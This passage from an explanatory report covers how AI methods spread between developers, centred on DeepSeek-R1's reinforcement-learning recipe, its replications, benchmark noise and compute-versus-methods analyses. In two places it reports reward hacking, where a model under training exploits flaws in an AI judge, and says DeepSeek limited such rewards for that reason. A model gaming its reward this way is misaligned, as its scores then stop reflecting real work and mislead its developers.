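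The opposing argument is that a secret can be worth keeping even if it lasts only a few months. Epoch AI notes that a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. The delay is longer if the follower first has to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they clearly don't get all their answers from others. However, some of those experiments must test their own ideas, so the compute figures don't show how much extra experimentation secrecy causes.

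These positions are compatible, because a company may have only one important secret at a time and still gain several months from it, as OpenAI did with o1. The o1 case suggests that when rivals can see a method's results, secrecy and training time together delay the best-prepared competitors by two to four months, and open-weight models take up to 8.5 months to catch up fully. Secrecy accounts for only part of these delays, since followers would have needed time to train their models even if they had known the method.

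The delay could grow if developers stop showing results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. The sample was small and not random, but the incentive is clear, because customers cannot distill a model that never leaves the company and rivals get no demonstration to react to.

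Competition currently pushes companies to release their best models, because a company that holds one back loses sales. Buck expects this pressure to weaken if one company gets well ahead, for example by using AI to speed up its own research. A two-month lead would then represent far more progress than it does today. Three of the people Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that even a determined company could keep such an advantage. They expected employees to leave, spies to get in, or another laboratory to make the same discovery.

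## DeepSeek-R1's training recipe and its replications

OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, but DeepSeek explained much of how it had trained R1 when it released the model on January 20, 2025. Within two weeks, outsiders had reproduced the method's characteristic effect on small models. Within ten weeks, two well-equipped groups had matched the results of one of DeepSeek's experiments on a medium-sized model. Neither group tried to repeat the training of R1 itself.

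### Learning from checked answers

R1's training relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means rewarding a model for answers that a program has checked and found correct. The method suits mathematics problems with a single numerical answer and programming tasks, where the checker can run the model's code on test cases.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question.
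2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares each reward with the group's average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely.

DeepSeek added a second reward, with equal weight, for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer, but it did not grade the reasoning itself. It did not use another AI model as the judge for these tasks because, over a long training run, a model tends to find and exploit flaws in such a judge, a problem known as reward hacking.

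Step 3 gives each answer an advantage, which has a simple formula:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std

Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, while mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

- The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73.
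- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the one correct answer and weakly away from each of the wrong ones. If three of the four answers had been correct, each of them would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct answer counts for more on a hard question than on an easy one. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

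GRPO also limits how much the model can change at once. Let rᵢ be the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximizes the average, over the group, of

min(rᵢAᵢ, clip(rᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The clip function replaces any rᵢ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, raising a good answer's probability by more than 20 percent in one round does not improve the training objective any further. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

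An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), uses the same kind of clipping but calculates advantages with a second model, the critic, which learns to predict rewards. The critic is typically as large as the model being trained, so GRPO saves a good deal of memory and computation by leaving it out. Still, GRPO doesn't seem to be essential. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper compares the two algorithms on a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but nearly caught up after DeepSeek tuned it.

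### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first used this method to make R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started with its own 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It prompted the model to reason before answering but gave it no worked examples. The model generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total.

During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words that suggest self-checking, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. By the end, the model scored 77.9 percent on the AIME, or 71.0 percent according to the January version of the paper. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and it was poor at tasks such as writing.

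To make a more useful model, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable examples of reasoning. Many came from R1-Zero, after DeepSeek had filtered out wrong answers and had people and another model rewrite the rest.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
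3. It had the resulting model answer many questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, while other AI models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used those softer scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

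DeepSeek later published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports AIME scores after each stage of training of 59.0, 74.0, 78.1 and finally 79.8 percent. The finished R1 scored only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, but far higher on AlpacaEval, where another model judges answers to general requests (87.6 against 24.7). R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability and was much simpler to imitate, so most replications targeted it.

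### What DeepSeek kept back

Besides the weights of its models, including R1-Zero, DeepSeek published the GRPO formula, the prompt, the reward rules and an outline of the four stages. It also described two approaches that had failed, searching through a tree of possible solutions and training a model to score individual reasoning steps, which spared readers some expensive experiments. But it left out several things that an outsider would need to repeat the work:

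- the training code
- the questions for reinforcement learning, with their reference answers
- the examples for fine-tuning, including the set of 800,000 from the third stage
- important settings, such as ε, the learning rate and the number of questions.

DeepSeek supplied many of the settings when the *Nature* paper appeared on September 17, 2025, eight months after R1. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. They call this setting crucial because a lower value can make the model worse and a higher one can make training unstable. With ε at 10, a good answer can become up to 11 times as likely, compared with 1.2 times at the usual 0.2. Someone who followed the January paper and filled the gap with the usual value would have trained quite differently from DeepSeek. The September paper includes only samples of the data.

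### The first two weeks

The first replication, SimpleRL, appeared on January 25, five days after R1. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model with 7 billion parameters that specializes in mathematics. Its AIME score rose from 16.7 to 33.3 percent, or from 5 to 10 of the test's 30 problems. On the much larger MATH test, its score rose from 52.4 to 77.2 percent.

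Zeng and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same 8,000 problems with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Its AIME score fell to 3.3 percent and its MATH score barely changed, so the problems alone do not explain the gain. During reinforcement learning, the model began to re-examine its reasoning, as DeepSeek's had.

Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a progress report published about two weeks after R1's release, lists several other small projects that followed it. TinyZero reproduced the self-checking behavior in a 3-billion-parameter model for less than $30. The developer Will Brown reproduced a minimal version of the training curve with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta.

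Brown used TRL, Hugging Face's training library, to which the company had just added GRPO. Users could now start a GRPO run with fewer than 20 lines of code. The example in the progress report rewards a small model for writing replies of about 20 characters. That reward is unrelated to reasoning, but the example shows how easily users could substitute their own.

Hugging Face also tested DeepSeek's six distilled models on MATH and got scores within about three points of the published ones. This supported the reported scores but did not test the training method, because Hugging Face ran the weights that DeepSeek had released.

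The training projects from these two weeks were small-scale replications. They showed that a model could learn to reason better from checked answers alone, but none of the resulting models came close to R1. SimpleRL's model scored 33.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 79.8 percent for R1.

### A match at 32 billion parameters

DeepSeek had also published a smaller-scale result that outsiders could more easily try to match. To test whether the method worked on a smaller model, it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a publicly downloadable base model with 32 billion parameters, in the same way as R1-Zero for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0 percent on the AIME, well below both R1-Zero and the version of the same Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

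A team from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University did so in *DAPO* (2025), a paper dated March 17. The team's first run used plain GRPO and reached 30 percent, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. Training was unstable, and the answers in a group tended to become nearly identical, which left GRPO little to compare. The team then added five fixes one after another.

| Version | What changed | AIME score (percent) |
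|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Training ignores answers that hit the length limit, instead of treating them as wrong | 36 |
| Clip-higher | The upper limit on making an answer likelier rises from 20 to 28 percent | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | A penalty grows gradually as an answer approaches the length limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Every token counts equally, so long answers have more influence | 42 |
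| Dynamic sampling | The model skips questions on which its answers are all correct or all wrong | 50 |

The largest gain, 8 points, came from dynamic sampling, which addresses the zero advantages in the GRPO formula. As the model improves, all of its sampled answers are correct on more questions, so a growing share of each batch provides no training signal. Because the team added each fix on top of the earlier ones, the table does not show how much each would have contributed alone.

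The DAPO team noted that other groups had had similar trouble and suggested that DeepSeek had left out critical details. DeepSeek's later disclosure of ε = 10 supports that suggestion, since the clip-higher fix loosens the same limit. But this setting can't explain the whole shortfall, because clip-higher added only 2 points. The team's first run may also have had different problems or a less suitable length limit.

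In March 2025, Hu, Zhang and colleagues, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reported in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that they had scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on three tests, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. They used PPO instead of GRPO, rewarded only correct answers and dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also changed one PPO setting from its usual value to 1.0, which had fixed PPO's poor results in DeepSeek's own comparison.

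| Test | DeepSeek's 32B experiment | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| MATH | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| GPQA | 55.0 | 55.5 |

The lead on the AIME is a third of one problem, so this is a tie. Hu and colleagues also emphasize that they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but they did not do less work overall, because each step used 8,192 answers, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Over about 1,200 steps, their model generated almost 10 million answers, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's did in 10,000 steps.

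The DAPO team's claim that it used half as many training steps as DeepSeek is a fairer comparison, because both teams updated their models on 512 answers at a time. But the step count excludes the answers that dynamic sampling discarded.

Both projects qualify as matched replications of the 32-billion-parameter experiment, although DAPO's evidence comes from a single test. They also show why a small-scale replication is a poor guide to who has the capability. Hu and colleagues applied their recipe to four sizes of general-purpose Qwen model, which scored 1.0 percent on AIME at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.5 at 1.5 billion, 17.9 at 7 billion and 48.1 at 32 billion. The smallest model still answered 31 percent of the easier MATH problems correctly. A student with one GPU could therefore see the method work, but would end up with a model that could solve almost no AIME problems.

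### How far "replicated within weeks" is true

People often say that others replicated R1 within weeks. Whether they did depends on what counts as R1.

| Date in 2025 | Days after R1 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20 | 0 | DeepSeek releases R1 and R1-Zero | Original |
| January 25 | 5 | SimpleRL trains a 7-billion-parameter model | Small-scale replication |
| By about February 3 | 14 | TinyZero trains a 3-billion-parameter model | Small-scale replication |
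| By about February 3 | 14 | TRL includes GRPO | Shared software |
| March 17 | 56 | DAPO reaches 50 on the AIME, against DeepSeek's 47 | Matched replication of the 32B experiment |
| March | 40 to 70 | Open-Reasoner-Zero reaches 48.1 | Matched replication of the 32B experiment |
| May 26 | 126 | Open-R1 completes its first planned step | Partial reproduction |
| September 17 | 240 | DeepSeek publishes more of its settings | Disclosure |

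The claim holds for the method's characteristic effect and for the 32-billion-parameter experiment, since eight to ten weeks still counts as "weeks", but not for R1 as a whole. Open-R1 set out to rebuild the missing parts of the entire process and took more than four months to complete its first step, which covered the distilled models. Reinforcement learning was planned for a later step.

None of these projects matched R1-Zero, the model that made the method famous, at full size, so they provide no date for such a replication. It is unclear whether anyone else has managed one. Other companies have since built large reasoning models, but they used their own base models and data, so high scores alone would not show that DeepSeek's recipe works as described.

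The lack of a replication is weak evidence that the task was too difficult. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about 198 hours, which would cost $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Training R1 brought the total to $294,000, not counting the base model, the failed experiments or the staff. A large AI company could easily have paid that, but anyone who wanted R1-Zero could download it. The company would probably have gained more by applying the method to its own model, just as most companies that could have copied GPT-3 built something else.

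### Groups that were already working on it

Five days is very little time to run experiments and write them up, but Zeng and colleagues explain that they had completed many of their experiments before R1 came out and had independently settled on a similar, simple approach. This suggests multiple discovery. Their use of PPO fits that account, since a group copying R1 would have had reason to choose GRPO, although PPO was also more familiar and easier to find in existing software.

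Moonshot's Kimi 1.5, released on the same day as R1, also used simple reinforcement learning without a search tree, as Zeng and colleagues point out. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said soon afterwards that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those OpenAI used for o1. At least four groups (HKUST, Moonshot, OpenAI and DeepSeek) therefore seem to have reached much the same method by January 2025.

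OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview had already pointed the later groups to reinforcement learning. SimpleRL came out five days after DeepSeek-R1 but 135 days after o1-preview. The longer interval is a more realistic estimate of how long a small academic group needed to demonstrate the approach on a small model after learning that it worked.

If DeepSeek had stayed silent, HKUST would probably have published its result anyway, perhaps within weeks. But a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 10 AIME problems would have attracted much less attention than R1 did, and few readers would have known whether the method kept working on large models, which was expensive to find out. The matched replications in March show R1's influence more clearly, because both used DeepSeek's published score as their benchmark. Even there, the result with PPO shows that the central idea was to train a base model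 at scale on checkable answers, and that GRPO was one convenient way to do it.

### Noise in the test scores

In April 2025, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues questioned many of the improvements reported since R1 in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine models 20 times each on the same tests, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance choices a model makes as it writes. The scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on small tests. The AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds more than 3 points. Running the same model on different hardware could shift its AIME score by up to 8 points.

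They then retested recent models under the same conditions. Many of these were DeepSeek's distilled models that other developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. Most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, the reported improvements all fell within the range of scores that DeepSeek's unmodified distilled model produced on repeated runs.

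This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's statement that reinforcement learning brought "significant further gains" on its distilled models. DeepSeek did not publish the figures. It may have used far more computation than the small public projects, in which case both findings could be right.

The criticism weakens the case for R1-Zero's method much less. A distilled model has already learned R1's way of reasoning from examples, so it has less to gain from additional training. R1-Zero and its replications started from base models, where Hochlehnert and colleagues found larger gains, although the results were often still worse than those of ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same models. They single out Open-Reasoner-Zero as a "consistent exception" that performed competitively. SimpleRL, by contrast, had reported a higher average on five tests than Alibaba's own fine-tuned model, 48.8 percent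 against 43.8.

The same noise could explain part of SimpleRL's jump from 5 to 10 AIME problems, but not its 25-point gain on the 500-problem version of MATH. The DAPO team averaged 32 evaluation runs for each score, which reduces the noise from between 5 and 15 points to between roughly 1 and 3. Several of the team's individual fixes brought gains of that size, so their ranking is doubtful. The original 17-point shortfall and the total 20-point improvement are much too large to be this kind of noise, though repeating the training might have given somewhat different results.

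### What Qwen models may have seen before

SimpleRL, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero all used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and researchers dispute how many of the test problems those models had seen during pretraining. Such exposure would make the replications look better than they were. A model that has memorized part of a test might need only a little reinforcement learning to produce the right answers, and its developers could mistake this for improved reasoning.

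The 2025 AIME offers a partial check because it took place after Alibaba had released the Qwen2.5 base models, so its problems cannot have been in their pretraining data. Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model scored 36.0 percent on it, 12 points lower than on the 2024 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored significantly lower on the newer exam, and they saw signs of overfitting to the older one. The 2025 exam may also have been harder. Alibaba's QwQ dropped by 16.5 points, but QwQ is also a Qwen model, so its drop could come from a harder exam or from earlier exposure to the 2024 problems. Still, scoring 36 percent on unseen problems requires real mathematical ability.

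Prior exposure to the test problems also cannot explain why the two March projects matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment, because all three used the same Qwen base model. If the problems were in that model's pretraining data, all three groups had the same advantage, though their scores may be too high.

The best evidence from outside the Qwen family comes from R1-Zero. Its base model's pretraining data ended in July 2024, before that year's Chinese national high school mathematics olympiad. R1-Zero scored 88.1 percent on the contest, compared with 43.2 percent for ordinary DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model. DeepSeek also took its reinforcement learning problems only from competitions before 2023 and removed about six million overlapping mathematical texts from its pretraining data, though it concedes its filter could miss paraphrased problems.

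This is DeepSeek's own evidence, and there was little independent evidence from non-Qwen models in the first weeks. Brown's Llama experiment used a very small model and reproduced only a minimal training curve. The early replications are therefore stronger evidence that the method works on Qwen models than that it works on any capable base model.

The choice of base model would matter even without any leaked test problems. SimpleRL started with a specialized mathematics model that scored 16.7 percent on the AIME before SimpleRL trained it, while Open-Reasoner-Zero's general-purpose model of the same size reached only 17.9 percent after training. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models have much of the potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power can bring it out. On this view, the replicators owed much of their speed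 to Alibaba, which had already paid for pretraining and released the weights.

### What survives the objections

The method almost certainly improves mathematical reasoning, at least when the base model is good enough. The gains appeared with two algorithms, at several model sizes and on tests large enough to rule out chance. Skilled company teams could reach DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter result within about ten weeks without its code, data or full settings. DeepSeek's omissions probably delayed the DAPO team, but by no more than the eight weeks between the two papers.

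The many small improvements reported on top of distilled models hold up much less well, as do conclusions about which algorithm is best. SimpleRL was published five days after R1, but that doesn't show how fast the idea spread, because the group had started before R1 came out. The March projects, which appeared eight to ten weeks after R1, are a better guide for groups that learned from it, though these teams had substantial computing resources and worked on a model about a twentieth the size of R1.

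## What rivals still lack once they have the idea

By the spring of 2025, R1-Zero's training method was public and free software could run it, but the groups that tried it used much smaller models. Turning an idea into a capability also takes compute, good data, experienced engineers and evidence that the idea works at the developer's own scale, and a rival that understands the idea may lack any of these.

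### How much of a model's score comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

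ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is the training compute. The period term covers methods and data that had spread through the field by the time of a model's release. The developer term covers what one company does better than others with the same compute, and the remainder is specific to a single model. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

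Dividing a period's effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts the effect into a compute multiplier. For the last period, which began in July 2024, this gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to get the same score.

That is a large saving, but the leaders' compute grew far more. The best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used roughly 5,000 times the training compute of the best model of the first, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Between those two models, the log-odds (the left side of the equation) rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantages 0.3. These gains were partly offset by a loss of 1.3 because GPT-4.5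 did worse than its compute and its developer's record predicted.

The frontier result depends on outside estimates of compute, since OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4.5. The main analysis also omits reasoning models because the data do not cover the compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. The study is therefore better evidence about ideas like the transformer than about the method behind o1 and R1.

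Methods matter much more for developers who want to reach an older level of performance with little compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period. Efficiency also varied widely between companies. Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. The estimate for DeepSeek is 2.3 times, but it is too imprecise to rule out no advantage. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom, so having a good method does not guarantee a good result.

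Some of this efficiency probably comes from other models. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models among a company's possible advantages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that when a larger model helps train a smaller one, researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, relied heavily on AI-written text.

### Effective compute

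Researchers combine hardware and methods in a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute

A method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute has an efficiency factor of 3. Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵, and one of them finds such a method. The table gives effective compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

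| Who has the method | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10-fold |
| Only the leader | 30 | 1 | 30-fold |
| Both | 30 | 3 | 10-fold |
| Only the follower | 10 | 3 | 3.3-fold |

A follower that copies the leader's method returns to the tenfold gap it started with. If the leader scores 80 percent with the method, Mertens and colleagues' estimate of β implies that the follower would score about 55 percent without it and 65 percent with it. The follower narrows the original gap only if it has a method that the leader lacks, and even then a threefold gain leaves the leader well ahead. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so it cannot expect to keep such an advantage for long.

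Effective compute is a simplification. As Epoch AI notes, it fits distillation badly, because copying a stronger model's answers lets a developer reach an existing level of ability with less compute but doesn't give the leader a way to go beyond it. The concept also relies on a method having the same efficiency factor in small and huge training runs, which is false for some of the most important ideas.

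### Ideas that pay off mainly in large runs

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent ones, whose benefit grows with the scale of training, and compute-independent ones, which help even developers with very little hardware. It puts the transformer in the first group. The second includes FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention on a GPU, and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order.

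Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this division in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with modern components replaced by older ones, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM (the usual recurrent network before 2017) to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, far below the estimated 22,000.

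They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The ratio grows because each design's error follows a power law. If the part of the error that training can remove falls with compute C as C^(−a) for the LSTM and C^(−b) for the transformer, with b larger than a, then the ratio grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the LSTM's compute.

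At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the figure used for a notable 2023 model, the extended curves put an early transformer at 352 times the efficiency of an LSTM. DeepMind's better balance between model size and data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on compute, account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

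The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers. Better tuning could shrink the gap.

If they are right, a small developer gains less from copying an idea than a large one does. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new methods may have been worth a factor of only 20, compared with thousands near the frontier. In the example above, a method worth a factor of 3 to the leader might be worth only 2 to the follower. The gap would then widen from tenfold to fifteenfold even though both had the idea.

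Compute-dependent ideas are also harder to recognize. A researcher who can run only small experiments may see a modest gain and move on. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, whereas the same approach became very important for models the size of GPT-4. The opposite error, pursuing an idea that works only at small scale, is also common. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

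### The cost of finding and testing ideas

The first experiments behind an important idea can still need little computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An Nvidia H100 GPU runs at roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s.

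| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention on a GPU | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's training data structures among many GPUs | Negligible | 50,000 |
| DeepSeekMoE | Uses only part of the network for each token | 1.2 × 10²³ | Not given |
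| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not given |

Barnett estimates that capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would separately capping hardware at eight H100s. In the full table, 18 of the 36 innovations used less than 10²¹ FLOP, and nine of those used a negligible amount. The hardware share is less certain because 13 entries have no hardware figure. An innovation can also meet one limit but exceed the other. ZeRO needed almost no computation, but its developers had to test it on a cluster as fast as about 50 H100s.

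These figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and all private work at closed laboratories. Barnett also excluded training after pretraining, so the sample does not include reinforcement learning on checked answers. On the other hand, most of these researchers had no strong reason to economize, and some could probably have managed with less.

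The compute needed for innovations is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If that trend continues, their median will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. The experiments on multi-token prediction used more compute than all of GPT-3's training.

Barnett's results fit with those of Gundlach and colleagues. The transformer's original experiments used about one eight-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, an amount small enough that many groups could have discovered it. Learning how valuable the transformer was in a very large model took far more compute. A follower can skip much of that computation once a leader has shown that a method works at scale, but it still has to test the method with its own model and data.

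### Data

A follower may have the right architecture but much worse training text. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, Patel and Han paired public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. At that scale, the newer data were worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

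The gains were mostly independent of each other, so a developer who lacked the better data could not make up for it by adopting the better recipe. In this experiment, however, all the data were public. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger crawl of the web, which its developers filtered with a program trained to pick useful text. A follower can download the filtered collection and get much of the benefit of that work.

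A rival cannot download the training data that leading companies commission for themselves. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks and automatic checkers they use for reinforcement learning. A university group that wanted to repeat R1's training would have had to assemble its own problems, because DeepSeek had not released the ones it used.

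Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. They also warn against concluding that model recipes are unimportant. Many recipe changes made larger training runs possible by preventing the calculations from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and a small experiment shows little of that benefit.

### Tacit knowledge

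Even a developer with chips, data and a full description of the method may lack the skill to use them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, examined this problem in nuclear weapons development, where governments had tried very hard to copy one another. Explicit knowledge can be written down and sent, as a diagram or computer file for example, while tacit knowledge has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compares tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. People acquire it by working with someone who already has it, or slowly by trial and error.

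The study, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. They said that a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. Countries that already knew a lot about the American bomb also took years to build their own. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took five years, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. None of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

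These times overstate how hard the design was to copy, because each country also had to produce the plutonium or uranium. The interviewees had a motive to emphasize their own judgment, since a ban on nuclear tests threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge both problems. They also found that a successful test helped other countries by proving the task was possible, much as o1 later helped OpenAI's rivals.

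Training a large model takes some knowledge that comes from experience. Patel and Han call the choice of training settings "a fine art", and when they used their own version of GPT-3's recipe, training became unstable on one text collection. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer using large batches and SGD, a simple training algorithm, but they cite other researchers who found settings that let SGD do almost as well as the standard algorithm. An engineer who has run many large jobs is more likely to know which settings to try, which warning signs to ignore and which small experiments to trust.

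Published code removes much of this difficulty. Anyone can copy a program exactly, whereas two castings of plutonium always differ a little. The code also includes small decisions that its developers never thought to describe, as Google's transformer code did. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, published suitable learning rates for small versions of it, and Patel and Han used those rates instead of searching for their own.

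Some knowledge that seems tacit is only secret, like the value of ε that DeepSeek chose for R1, and rivals can use it as soon as its owner publishes it. But code doesn't give them the ability to work out why a run on thousands of GPUs is failing. Similarly, a lack of skilled staff was part of the reason Iraq still had no nuclear bomb in 1991, even though its weapons program had acquired furnaces, presses and relevant computer programs from abroad.

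AI developers can probably recreate missing skills much faster than weapons designers could. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive, while a machine learning team can run hundreds of small experiments in a month. The DAPO team found its own fixes for unstable training within eight weeks of R1's release. Problems that appear only in the largest runs take longer to learn about because each attempt is so expensive, and developers who are short of compute get less experience with them.

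### Whether copying closes a tenfold gap

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI argues that these shortages usually keep a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute from catching up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company that far behind could try to catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Each strategy narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leader.

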